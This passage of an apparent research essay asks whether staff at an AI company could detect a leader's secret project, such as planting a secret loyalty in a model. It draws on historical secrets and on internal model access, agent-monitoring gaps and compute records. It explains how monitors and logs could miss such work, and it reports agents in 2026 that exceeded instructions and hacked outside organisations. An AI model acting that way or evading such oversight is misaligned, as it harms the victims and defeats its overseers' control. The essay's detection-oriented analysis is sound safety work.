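The two men found that Yoo had claimed the surveillance law did not apply in wartime without mentioning its section on wartime. That section allows the government to conduct surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply for the rest of the war. They also found that he had described some of the programme's activities inaccurately. Ashcroft later wrote that, until they explained this to him, he had been approving the authorisations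 "based on a misimpression of those activities". He had signed about twenty authorisations by then, one roughly every 45 days.

The programme's legal case had one author and went unreviewed for nearly two years. It began to fail within months of a second competent lawyer reading it. The omissions were easy to see in the memos, but permission to read the memos was hard to get, and each new reader depended on the White House or on someone it had already admitted. Goldsmith had to ask for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, to be admitted. Comey joined the readers in January 2004 and agreed with their concerns.

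That March, while Ashcroft was in hospital, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to his bedside with a new authorisation. According to Comey, Ashcroft told them that Comey was now the acting attorney general, and they left after about five minutes. The next day the president renewed the programme on Gonzales's certification instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. Within a week the president agreed to change some of the programme's activities and stop others.

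This case gives some support to the view that staff would notice. The White House had picked Philbin itself, and he still found the flaws, so choosing insiders doesn't guarantee their agreement. A few senior people who were willing to resign together also got a president to change the programme, but they did not make it public. The public learned of it in December 2005, more than four years after it began, when The New York Times described part of it. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the administration's request.

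At least one of its sources was an outsider whom the White House had never cleared for the programme. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in the Justice Department's intelligence office, later said publicly that he had contacted the newspaper. He had noticed that some applications to the surveillance court followed a special route, bypassing most of the lawyers and judges who usually handled them. This fits the inspectors general's finding that admitting so few lawyers and judges to the programme had unbalanced the workload in both his office and the court. Tamm noticed how the programme's secrecy had changed a procedure he knew well, even though he could not see what the programme collected.

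The case gives another estimate of how often insiders expose a secret. If 85 people knew for four years and two months, and the secret had an even chance of being exposed in that time, each had about a 0.2% chance a year of exposing it. At that rate, a project with five insiders would have a 1% chance of exposure in a year. The 0.2% figure is rough, and probably too high for the people on the list, because it counts only those at Hayden's first briefing and Tamm was not one of them.

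### Who exposed them

None of these secrets became public because a member of the original group had a change of heart. The government itself announced the atomic bomb. Soldiers, a foreign magazine and then government lawyers uncovered Iran–Contra. Newly admitted lawyers brought the surveillance programme's flaws to light, and a newspaper with at least one source outside the programme revealed its existence. No participant exposed any of the three secrets in Grimes's study either. The sample is tiny, and it leaves out any secret programme that an insider stopped early by objecting in private. Still, it suggests that an AI company should worry more about whether new people will join an access list than about whether the people already on it are honest.

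An ordinary employee might learn more by asking who has joined a project lately than by asking what it does. If the chief executive chose all its members and they have not changed for two years, nobody new has read its files in that time. Such a project is probably innocent, but a mistake like Yoo's, or something worse, can go uncorrected in it.

Yoo's work came to light because he left for another job and the White House had to choose a successor. A chief executive can also avoid this kind of exposure by giving secret work to an AI system, which would not leave for another job. The work could include preparing training data for a secretly loyal model. Davidson and colleagues worry that automation will remove the people who might refuse to help. It would also remove their successors, who might expose the work.

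### Where the comparison with a company fails

A company cannot keep people quiet as well as a government can. The government investigates people before it clears them and may keep checking them afterwards, while an AI company hires researchers for their talent, often from its rivals, and may lose them within a year or two. The classified version of the inspectors general's report opens with a warning that improper disclosure may bring criminal penalties. An AI engineer who tells a journalist about a suspicious project would usually risk losing her job and shares and being sued, although stealing trade secrets is also a crime.

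Loyalty matters as much as punishment. The operators at Oak Ridge wanted to win the war, and the people in Hayden's conference room had watched the attacks on New York and Washington only weeks earlier. Few engineers would feel as strongly about protecting their employer. A chief executive might inspire something closer to that loyalty by telling project members that they were keeping a dangerous technology out of a hostile country's hands, and some would believe him with good reason. But he would lose that advantage once they saw that the work was really for him. For these reasons, a company insider who understands a plot is probably more likely to expose it than the 0.2% figure from the surveillance programme suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

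However, the government that keeps these people quiet also has checks that companies lack. No law obliges a chief executive to tell a committee about a new closed project and then wait 30 days. His company need not keep a record, outside his control, of who has access, and his lawyers do not have the standing that let Comey and Mueller refuse a president. If the company's general counsel resigned over a project, her duty of confidentiality might prevent her from explaining why, and the remaining staff would see her leave for "personal reasons".

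The two kinds of secrecy can also combine. A company that works on a special access programme as a contractor has cleared staff, criminal penalties for disclosure and a lawful reason to tell everyone else nothing. The chief executive doesn't control the programme, because the department approves who may join it, but his own directors and safety researchers can't look inside unless the department admits them. If he hid work of his own in the programme, other employees would assume that the government required the secrecy. The department's overseers would be almost the only people outside the project who could ask whether that work belonged there, and they might not know enough about AI models to recognise it.

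## What employees knew of undisclosed corporate projects and contracts

Companies can't threaten most of their staff with prison for talking, but some have still hidden large projects from nearly all their employees. Google hid a censored search engine for China, and Volkswagen hid software that cheated emissions tests. Microsoft's case is less clear, because its leaders say they also didn't know what an Israeli intelligence unit was doing with Microsoft's cloud service. None of the three was a power grab, but in each, people kept something from colleagues who would probably have objected, and reporters or prosecutors later pieced together much of what each group knew.

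### Google's search engine for China

In 2016 a handful of Google executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing a search engine that the Chinese government would accept. Engineers started building it in early 2017 as a phone app codenamed Dragonfly. The app would show no results for phrases such as "human rights" and "student protest", and would link each person's searches to their phone number. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees. The plan stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018.

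Managers told some Dragonfly staff that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with colleagues outside it. Two sources said that Google's leaders often discussed it verbally and took no notes at high-level meetings, to leave less of a paper trail. According to Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on Dragonfly in 2017, Google's China head, Scott Beaumont, also kept the project's teams apart, so that they had to go through his staff even on technical questions. Zunger called this "highly unusual", since people on even extremely confidential projects at Google normally talked freely to one another.

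People on the project couldn't check what their managers told them either. Beaumont said that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told Chinese officials he wanted to return to their market. Yet managers forbade the Dragonfly teams to raise the matter with Brin, Pichai or the company's legal chief. When the news broke, Brin told employees that he had known nothing about the project, and two sources suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's views to reassure employees. If Brin's account is true, a few hundred employees knew about a project that he, then a director of Google's parent company, did not, and an employee who assumed the board had approved it would have been wrong.

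Some people who disliked the project left it quietly. After the story appeared, one employee wrote on an internal forum that they had asked to leave Dragonfly because it made them uncomfortable. The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018) reports that this person's vice president would not discuss the project without a verbal promise of secrecy. Another member of the same team had decided to leave Google, largely because of Dragonfly.

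The Dragonfly case gives another rough estimate of how often insiders expose a secret. If 300 people knew for 18 months, and by then the secret had an even chance of coming out, each had about a 0.15% chance a year of exposing it. That is close to the 0.2% for President Bush's surveillance programme, although Google's engineers risked losing their jobs, not going to prison. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because many of the 300 must have joined partway through. Even at twice the 0.15% rate, a five-person version of Dragonfly would have had only about a 1.5% chance of exposure in a year.

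#### The reviewers

Google normally has lawyers, privacy staff and security staff review every new product. In January 2017 Zunger got the job of writing Dragonfly's privacy review. When the reviewers told Beaumont what they planned to examine, including whether Chinese users would control their own data, he answered, according to Zunger, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions". The privacy and security teams, six to eight people in total, continued the review. Their report of more than a dozen pages warned that Google would find it difficult, if not impossible, to resist Chinese demands for people's data.

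Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders. After several postponements, the meeting took place in late June 2017, but Zunger and the security team missed it because nobody told them. He thought this was deliberate. Three other people who worked on the project backed his account of Beaumont's attitude. Caesar Sengupta, a Google executive, denied on Twitter that anyone had sidelined the privacy and security teams. Gallagher (2018) pointed out in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that Sengupta did not mention his own leading role in the project.

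The reviewers knew about the project, understood what was wrong with it and put their reasons in writing, which is all that detection requires. But Pichai strongly supported Dragonfly, so even a fair hearing might not have changed much. Zunger left for another job that year and spoke publicly only in November 2018, after other people had exposed the project.

However, Google's privacy staff found out from The Intercept how Dragonfly's engineers were using search data. The engineers collected the searches that people typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and used them to work out which websites a Google search in China would have to hide. Company rules required privacy staff to review this kind of analysis. The team confronted the executives in charge, who withdrew the engineers' access to the data. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended”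 After Internal Confrontation* (2018) cites two sources who said that this effectively ended Dragonfly.

Public anger and pressure from American politicians also mattered, but the privacy team seems to have achieved more with one undisclosed dataset than Zunger had with a long report on the whole project. Zunger had asked executives to reconsider a decision, whereas the privacy team could show that engineers had broken an existing rule, and by then the project was no longer secret. If an AI company required someone outside each project to approve its training data, staff could report a breach of that rule without having to prove what anyone intended.

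#### Tracing the project from outside

Most of Google's staff learned about Dragonfly from the news. Managers responded by shutting off access to documents about it, then restored access one document at a time. Some of the engineers who had been trusted with the project told their colleagues what they knew, and one posted a memo in early September on an internal mailing list for ethical concerns. The engineer had found at least 215 people who seemed to be working on Dragonfly full time, and code that dated back to May 2017. Pichai had told staff that the work was in its "early stages", but the engineer thought this seemed wrong because screenshots showed an app in "a pretty advanced state".

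According to The Intercept (2018), the personnel department emailed employees who had opened or saved the memo and ordered them to delete it. The emails contained trackers that reported when people had read them. The memo's author also wrote that Dragonfly's engineers had been "quick to hide all of their code" once the news was out, which suggests that colleagues could read it before then. So for over a year, engineers outside the project could probably have found some of the code, but few would have had a reason to search for two apps called Maotai and Longfei until the news leaked.

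After Google said in December 2018 that it had no plans to launch Dragonfly, a group of employees who had never worked on the project kept investigating it. The Intercept (2019) reported that they could still see changes to the code of the two apps, and that they counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February combined. They also found about 100 people still assigned to the project's cost centre, the budget heading that paid for it, and suspected that work was continuing.

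The employees' evidence that work on Dragonfly was continuing was weaker than it looked. The project had produced between 150 and 500 changes a month since August 2017, so a little over 200 a month was near the bottom of its usual range. Managers had told engineers to finish what they were doing before moving, which would explain some of the changes. Sengupta had also told the team that the company was still updating its cost centres to match people's actual work, so the list of 100 may have been out of date. One source familiar with Dragonfly believed it had already ended. Google said publicly in March 2019 that no work was happening on it, and Fortune (2019) reported that a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that July that the company had terminated it.

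These employees could check their leaders' statements against records their leaders had not written for them, which few people in the secret defence programmes could do. But they were counting code changes without knowing their purpose. Several Google employees resigned, partly because management would not say plainly what was happening. Meyer (2018), *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine*, reports that as many as 1,400 took part in the earlier protest. All of them were reacting to something journalists had already published.

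### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen hid its fraud for much longer. In 2006 its engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and realised it couldn't satisfy both customers and the new emissions rules. They wrote software, known as a defeat device, that recognised official tests and ran the pollution controls fully during them. The controls worked much less on the road, where some cars released up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. The Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen* dates the deception from about May 2006 to about November 2015.

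Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who knew about Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software. In January 2017, when the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, prosecutors announced charges against six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. More people than that must have understood the software. As part of its plea, Volkswagen admitted that some engineers objected to it in the autumn of 2006 and took their objection to a supervisor, who told them to go ahead and not get caught.

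An engineer worried about the software might well have taken her concern to some of the Volkswagen employees who were later charged. The Justice Department lists Bernd Gottweis, a supervisor responsible for quality management and product safety from 2007 to 2014, and Jürgen Peter, who worked in the same group and dealt with the regulators for part of 2015. Oliver Schmidt ran the company's environment and engineering office in Michigan. At Google, the reviewers opposed the project and executives excluded them. If the charges against Gottweis and Peter are right, some of Volkswagen's reviewers were helping its project.

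If only the six people charged had known, and each had a 5% chance a year of exposing the fraud, the chance of exposure over nine years would have been about 94%. No insider told the regulators until the last few weeks, so the real chance per person was probably far below 5%. Many of these people had helped to build or defend the software and would have been confessing to a crime, so they had a stronger reason to keep quiet than most of Dragonfly's engineers did.

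Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found the problem by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Their results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagen models emitting many times the legal limit, and Californian regulators began to ask why. Volkswagen gave them false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 one of its employees disobeyed his supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the software, and the company admitted the cheating that September. The court also convicted Volkswagen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Justice Department.

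When the employee spoke, regulators already had measurements that the company couldn't explain, so he only had to give the reason for them. By contrast, an engineer who came forward in 2008 would have been asking regulators to take her word over her company's.

A defeat device resembles a narrow secret loyalty, since both hide a product's bad behaviour during tests. The researchers got around the software because anyone can buy a car and drive it somewhere the designers didn't plan for. Customers can also test a released AI model in ways its designers didn't plan for, but they can't test one a company keeps in-house.

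### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area of the cloud. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to plan air strikes in Gaza.

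The accounts of who knew what differ sharply:

- *Nadella.* The leaked documents record him calling the partnership "critical", but they don't seem to state outright what the unit meant to do with the storage. Microsoft says that he was at the meeting for only ten minutes, that its purpose was cybersecurity, and that the company was unaware of any surveillance of civilians.
- *The engineers.* A dedicated team worked with the unit, in daily contact, and some of its members had served there. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, drawing on The Guardian, says that Microsoft asked its engineers not to refer to the unit by name.
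- *Managers at the Israeli subsidiary.* An intelligence source said that nobody was supposed to tell them exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had told them that it had run out of space and that the files were audio.
- *Other staff.* Employees elsewhere relied on press reports about Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military. In May 2025 one engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference to protest.

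Microsoft also insisted that the work was never a "'secret' or tented project", and "tented" is the word OpenAI uses for its closed teams. If so, Microsoft kept most of its staff unaware of the work without formally compartmentalizing it. Engineers only had to avoid the customer's name and observe an ordinary duty of confidentiality.

#### Two reviews of the same records

By May 2025 employees had raised enough concerns for Microsoft to investigate. Microsoft (2025) said that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Arab News, relaying The Guardian, reported that Microsoft based this conclusion on assurances from staff in Israel, and that executives at headquarters later feared those staff had hidden information from them. An analyst at the Institute for Human Rights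 and Business similarly writes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

After The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which it announced on 15 August. On 25 September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had looked only at the company's own business records, such as accounts and emails. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including figures for the Israeli ministry's storage use in the Netherlands.

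Some of those figures must have existed in May. The leaked documents put the Israeli military's data in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although they don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Somebody at Microsoft had been billing for that storage, but the amount looked suspicious only after an outside report, because companies normally welcome large orders from a defence ministry. An accountant at an AI company who saw an unusually large payment from a government agency would similarly have little reason to suspect anything.

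Neither review examined the recordings. Microsoft doesn't open customers' files in this kind of investigation, and Smith presented this as a matter of principle. It is a good principle, but it meant that the company could not establish from its own records what the unit was storing. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on Israeli intelligence officers, people on the customer's side who had "information we could not access".

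Several Israeli managers then lost or left their jobs. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of the subsidiary was leaving after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Some managers in the subsidiary's governance department had also left. Microsoft has not publicly attributed any of the departures to the inquiry. When it closed the investigation the following month, it promised tougher checks before security contracts and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

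If Microsoft's account is right, a subsidiary hid information from headquarters. In a power grab, leaders would be hiding information from the staff below them, and reviews like Microsoft's would be less reassuring, because the company's leaders commissioned both. A chief executive with something to hide would choose the law firm, set its questions and decide how much of its report to publish. He could also arrange to hear as little as possible about what a friendly customer was doing, and then truthfully deny knowing about it.

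### AI models on classified networks

Leaders could hide a power grab in an undisclosed contract partly because confidentiality is normal in business. A classified contract would hide it better, because leaders could cite the law as their reason for secrecy. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies agreed to put their models on classified government networks. Anthropic and OpenAI are among those that have announced such work for the US government, so their employees know that it exists. Employees can learn much less from the announcements about what officials do with the models, and those without clearances can't find out by asking.

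Whether a company can see how its model is used depends largely on who runs the machines. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli ministry does on a government cloud that other companies supply. Its reviews therefore covered neither. An AI developer would have the same problem if it gave an agency a copy of a model to run on the agency's own hardware. Even if its usage policy forbade mass surveillance, the developer would be relying on the agency to report its own violations.

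If the developer runs the model itself, its cleared engineers may see the usage logs, or at least how heavily officials use the system. They may not be able to share this with the colleagues who wrote the usage policy. They could also feel loyal to both the company and the government. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's investigators asked whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military. Microsoft has since said it will review its oversight of security clearances in certain countries. It wants to make sure "that our employees understand how to navigate" the requirements (The National, 2026).

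A chief executive might use such an agreement to give a few allied officials a model without guardrails, for purposes the rest of the government would not accept. He might instead plant a secret loyalty in the copy that goes onto the network, so that an agency would come to depend on a system that favoured him. Employees would have some chance of catching either plan, but a smaller one than employees had at Google.

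If engineers adapt the model on the company's ordinary systems before it reaches the network, colleagues might notice a variant that no public product uses. Google's staff similarly noticed changes to two apps that the company said it had no plans to launch. But government customers have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses fewer requests. Because that explanation is true of most such variants, most people who ask will accept it even when it is a cover story. Once the engineers move the work to classified machines, the evidence disappears from the shared repository.

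Independent reviewers could compare the delivered model with the one the company tested, if the government cleared them. The company could also request a clearance for a safety researcher whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Without such a person, the chief executive might have chosen every employee who can see the contract work. Volkswagen's internal checks had a similar weakness, because some of the people responsible for quality allegedly took part in the fraud.

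Officials on the government side of a secret contract might talk about it. Intelligence officers described Unit 8200's secret archive of recordings to journalists, so secrecy laws don't guarantee silence. But those officers knew what the recordings were for, whereas a secretly loyal model would look like an ordinary helpful assistant to an official using it.

The remaining check is outside measurement, which exposed Volkswagen's cheating because ordinary people could buy the cars. Nobody outside the government can test a model on a classified network, but the agency using it can, and Policy Gradients argues that it has every reason to. Such testing is probably the best protection against a planted loyalty, if the agency has people who know how to test for one. It does not help if the chief executive and senior officials are working together. In that case, the people most likely to notice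 are the few engineers who prepared the model and the colleagues who wonder why it had to be prepared separately.

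## What staff can see of internal models and computing power

A model that stays off classified networks starts out on the company's ordinary systems, where staff can see some of what happens to it. How much they see depends on how widely the company shares new models internally and who can read the records of the chips that train and run them. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had published some figures on both, but they chose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

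### In-house before the public knows

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and the usual wait before release may have shortened since then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* contrasts GPT-4 with GPT-5, which outside testers had for only three weeks before its release in 2025. According to a footnote, OpenAI's own staff may have had GPT-5 for longer, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

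Claude Mythos Preview is a better-documented case. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, although Axios had already written about it in March. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally" in the later stages of its development, and cites the company's estimate that it made staff about four times as productive. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company polled 130 of its research staff about the model in March. So during the six weeks before Anthropic announced the model, probably more than a hundred employees were using it and knew roughly how good it was.

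An employee can learn little about a power grab from the length of that period, because exclusive access depends on who inside the company can use a model. A company could announce a model as soon as training ended and still reserve a stronger version for three people. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned in January 2025 that a few individuals might decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. Mythos Preview was not used in that kind of secrecy, because so many employees could see what it did.

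An employee might learn of a model she can't use if, for example, she sees a large training run finish without a new model appearing in the company's tools, or comes across test scores that no available model could achieve. The people who test models are best placed to notice, because they get access before everyone else. METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic stress-tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before opening it to staff generally. A tester who found, a month after examining a model, that none of her colleagues had heard of it would have good reason to ask why it hadn't been released to them.

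Outsiders have occasionally seen such scores too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "We redacted a lot" from the published version because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A company worried about leaks would have the same reasons to keep those details from most of its own staff.

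*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that developers may hold back models that greatly speed up AI research, to avoid helping their competitors. If such a model were never released, other staff would not get to see the finished product the way OpenAI's staff did with o1.

Staff also need to know which version of a model they are looking at. Internal models change constantly through short-lived variants, and the guide doesn't require a new risk report for a small change alone, such as a new system prompt. By that standard, the line in Grok 3's system prompt that told the model to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump would probably not have triggered a report. Anyone relying on official reports would have had to wait for the next quarterly update, which might have mentioned it, but an engineer who could open the prompt would have seen the line immediately.

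### Who can use a model without guardrails

Employees usually encounter models without safeguards through testing. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic kept such versions of Mythos Preview alongside the standard model during training. It used one in a trial that measured how much the model helped people plan laboratory work with viruses. It also tested such versions on evading safeguards and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion).

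The influence tests are the hardest to monitor for signs of a power grab. If a leader wanted help with his own political campaign, a suitable model would already be running, and a legitimate team would already be asking it how to change people's minds. If he joined that team's access list, his requests would look much like theirs. A colleague could tell them apart only by reading them closely enough to see that he was asking about a real bill or minister.

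Companies publish little about how many people can use these versions. The guide recommends that they report how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, distinguishing people who can send requests to a model from those who can train it further or access its weights. It also recommends that they count access to versions with reduced safeguards separately, and state whether they log every session and look for unusual patterns of use. The guide acknowledges that some of its recommendations, especially on insiders, go beyond current industry practice.

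The guide's count would include people who can access the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. This is sensible because most colleagues will have moved to a newer model and would be unlikely to notice who was still using the old one.

Even a company that followed all this advice might tell its staff nothing. The guide recommends sending the figures on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since describing the controls could show a malicious employee how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues say a developer should disclose "who has access", with the approximate number of people and their seniority, but this is not among their four priority disclosures, which cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, monitoring and human review of changes to the training process. They also concede that outsiders can hardly check what a company reports about its internal models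 without access of their own.

For detecting a power grab, the seniority of the people with guardrail-free access matters more than their number. A total of forty could consist entirely of testers or include the chief executive. A company's defences may also be too weak to stop a determined insider. The guide quotes a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic admitted that it could not yet defend against "sophisticated insiders", by which it meant people such as spies, not a chief executive who can override the controls.

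An employee with ordinary technical access could still check some of what the company tells her. Suppose it says that it logs every session with the guardrail-free model. If she uses the model, she can look for her own sessions in the log, but she can't tell whether other people's are missing. An infrastructure engineer could check more by comparing the log with the number of requests the model's servers handled, without reading any conversations. If the servers handled 10,000 requests in a week and the log contains 9,400, then 600 requests went unrecorded. The gap might come from a fault or from a test the company deliberately left out of the log, but somebody would have to explain it, and the engineer could repeat the count the following week.

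#### What the monitors look for

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it monitors its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic system checks every action an agent takes on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 the system checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system reviews agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 a week reach a person.

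This is a large effort, and people can read 50 cases a week properly. But software selects the one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts that a person sees, and it searches for agents that do things nobody authorised. An agent that drafts a plan to get rid of a troublesome director at the chief executive's request is following instructions, so it might not be flagged at all.

The checks also have weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. A company's engineers might find such gaps too, if they were allowed to look. Someone who wanted to hide a project would have good reason to keep track of any that remained unfixed.

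### How quickly companies noticed their own agents

The hacking incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long a company can take to notice what its own systems are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure.

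OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company shut down the service that hosted its training environments on the day of the discovery and later restored it with many more restrictions. The agents had been active outside the company and had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Anthropic's case took longer to come out. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of the models was internal, and another, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest test. Anthropic took at most that long to notice, since it may have known for some time before it told the public.

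Both companies employ many people who worry about this behaviour, and they had strong reasons to catch it early. But these delays don't necessarily show how long a leader's secret project would go unnoticed.

Hugging Face, a victim outside the company, had its own engineers and records and a motive to investigate. But nobody outside the company would have reason to investigate a secretly loyal model until it acted on its loyalty, which might be years after its training.

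OpenAI's leaders also wanted to know what had happened. They could order any team to hand over its records and could stop the work that day. A chief executive behind the attack could have narrowed the inquiry, just as he could narrow a review like Microsoft's.

The agents had exceeded their instructions, too, and a company can build an alarm for that much more easily than for a person who is authorised to approve their own requests. In September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A model that did what a leader had secretly trained it to do would appear in such a report only if someone else found out.

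A human plot might be easier to catch in other ways. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, but a secret project could last for months. Unlike an agent, its members would also have lunch with colleagues, change jobs and have second thoughts.

The incidents are more reassuring about what people can reconstruct afterwards. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. It could do so six weeks after the attack because the records had survived. An employee who became suspicious of a closed project a year too late might also be able to reconstruct it, if the company had kept its logs and she got permission to read them.

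### How a company shares out its chips

Leaders can restrict access to a model by changing a few permissions, but the model still needs hardware to run on. AI companies train and run models on clusters, which are thousands of servers joined by a fast network. Each server holds several graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. Companies almost never have enough chips for everyone, so they ration them.

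A researcher who wants to train a model submits a job that specifies the program, the number of chips, the expected running time and the team whose quota it will use. Software called a scheduler queues the job and starts it when enough chips are free, taking account of its priority and the team's quota. Managers set the quotas, usually after some debate.

*Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes how OpenAI divided machines among its research teams. A file listed how many machines each team had in a cluster, and software reserved that number for them. When someone submitted a job, the system checked the person's team and let the job use that team's machines. Low-priority jobs could run on any team's idle machines, so teams could borrow capacity without asking one another.

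OpenAI has probably changed the details since 2021, but they show two ways to obtain chips for a closed project. A project with its own quota needs a line in the file, where the engineers who maintain the file will see a team name and a number. A project that only borrows idle machines doesn't need a line, but its work would stop whenever the owners wanted their chips back. That would be inconvenient for a long training run but tolerable for many short experiments.

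A job leaves several kinds of record, and different people can normally read each of them. AI companies seldom publish their own arrangements, so this is what usually happens on large clusters:

| Record | What it contains | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Who submitted a job, for which team, how many chips, when it ran | Other users, unless administrators hide it |
| Quotas | How many chips each team may use | Infrastructure engineers, team leaders, senior managers |
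| Machine readings | How hard each chip is working, network traffic, faults | Infrastructure engineers |
| Project files | Code, training data, results | Project members and some administrators |
| Bills | Cost by department or supplier | Finance staff |

Users can often see a cluster's whole job queue. Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing, lets every user see everyone else's jobs by default, according to its public documentation. Administrators can hide other people's jobs from users with a single setting, but the chief administrators can always see every job. On clusters like OpenAI's, which use software called Kubernetes, engineers can limit each person's view to part of the system. A closed project can therefore hide its jobs from other researchers fairly easily, but not from the people who run the cluster, unless it includes them or has its own cluster.

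Those people can learn something about a project from its chip use, without opening a file. A large training run keeps many chips working in step for days, pausing at intervals to save a copy of the model. Chip use is less regular when a model is answering questions, because requests arrive unevenly. An experienced engineer could often tell from this that a project described as only testing a model was training one, but not what the model was being trained to do.

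The project could also rent chips from an outside supplier. The company's infrastructure team would then see nothing, and the evidence would be the supplier's bill. Companies may also increasingly let AI systems allocate chips. Until now, a person has had to set the quotas that the scheduling software applies, and that person might remember an odd request. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* already recommends that companies report how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions such as allocating compute and approving training runs.

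#### A large shift that barely changed the total

Someone who sees only the total computing power allocated can miss large shifts between models, as OpenAI's figures for August 2026 show. On 7 August the company found early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease.

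The rest can be worked out from those three numbers. If the original Astra allocation is 1, it fell by 0.592, and the other models gained 85% of that, about 0.503. That was a 17.2% increase for them, so they must have started with about 2.93. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the chips before the change, and the total fell from 3.93 to about 3.84, or a little over 2%.

So an employee who watched only the total would have seen almost no change while a leading class of models lost more than half its chips. OpenAI was not hiding this shift, and the affected researchers obviously knew about it. But the total would also barely change if a leader moved chips from ordinary work to a secret project. OpenAI observed that researchers quickly find uses for spare chips, so there is seldom an idle block whose disappearance anyone would notice.

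Somebody at OpenAI could see the full breakdown. The company also sorted its Astra experiments by purpose and found that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips they used went to testing safety and security improvements. Such sorting depends on accurate descriptions of the experiments, and members of a closed project could falsely describe their runs as safety tests.

### The promise of 20%

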